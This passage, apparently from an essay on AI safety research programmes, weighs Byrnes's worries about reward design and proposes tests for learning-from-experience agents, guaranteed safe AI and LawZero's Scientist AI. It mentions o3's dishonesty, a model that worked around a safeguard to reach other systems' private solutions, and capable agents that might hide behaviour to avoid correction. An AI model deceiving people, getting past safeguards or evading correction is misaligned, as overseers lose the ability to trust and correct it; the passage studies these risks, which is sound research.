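He states some of this more confidently than his arguments allow. He shows that several suggested rewards could go wrong and invites readers to propose others, but this doesn't prove that every reward would go wrong. A network that turns feedback into rewards could also learn from human text what people mean, so a reward need not be a crude formula written in code. He also thinks a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody has found it. He may have been too optimistic when he wrote, in a comment under his post, that he expected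 companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon and without new ideas. More than a year later, OpenAI reported a model that worked around a safeguard to reach other systems' private solutions.

### What would decide between the programmes

Researchers could test Silver and Sutton's claim about correction by giving increasingly capable agents a reward with a known flaw, letting users correct it through feedback, and allowing some of the agents to learn that correction is coming. If the more capable agents accept correction as readily as the others, even when they could avoid it unnoticed, that would be evidence against Byrnes's view. If the more capable agents are more likely to hide the behaviour that triggers correction, learning from experience loses its main safety benefit as agents improve. Detecting this behaviour would require an independent method, such as a simulated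 world where the researchers can see everything.

The test of guaranteed safe AI is whether a certified bound on failures holds when an agent is trying to break it. Suppose one team certifies that a controller for a small power network fails in at most one run in 1,000. Another team then trains an agent to find plans that the verifier accepts, and carries out those plans on a physical copy of the network. If 10,000 such runs produce about ten failures or fewer, the model has held up under the kind of search that usually exposes its errors. If they produce hundreds, the model did not match the network closely enough for the bound to hold, even though the proof about the model was correct. Repeating the test on larger networks, and then on ones that people use, would show how widely the method works.

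The Scientist AI needs two tests. LawZero could ask a trained predictor questions whose answers affect the outcome, as in the bank example, and see whether it shifts towards self-fulfilling forecasts. It could also compare the predictor with an agent trained on the same data and computing power. If the predictor is honest but far less useful, companies under competitive pressure will probably keep building agents, and the predictor's value will depend on how well it works as a guardrail for those agents.
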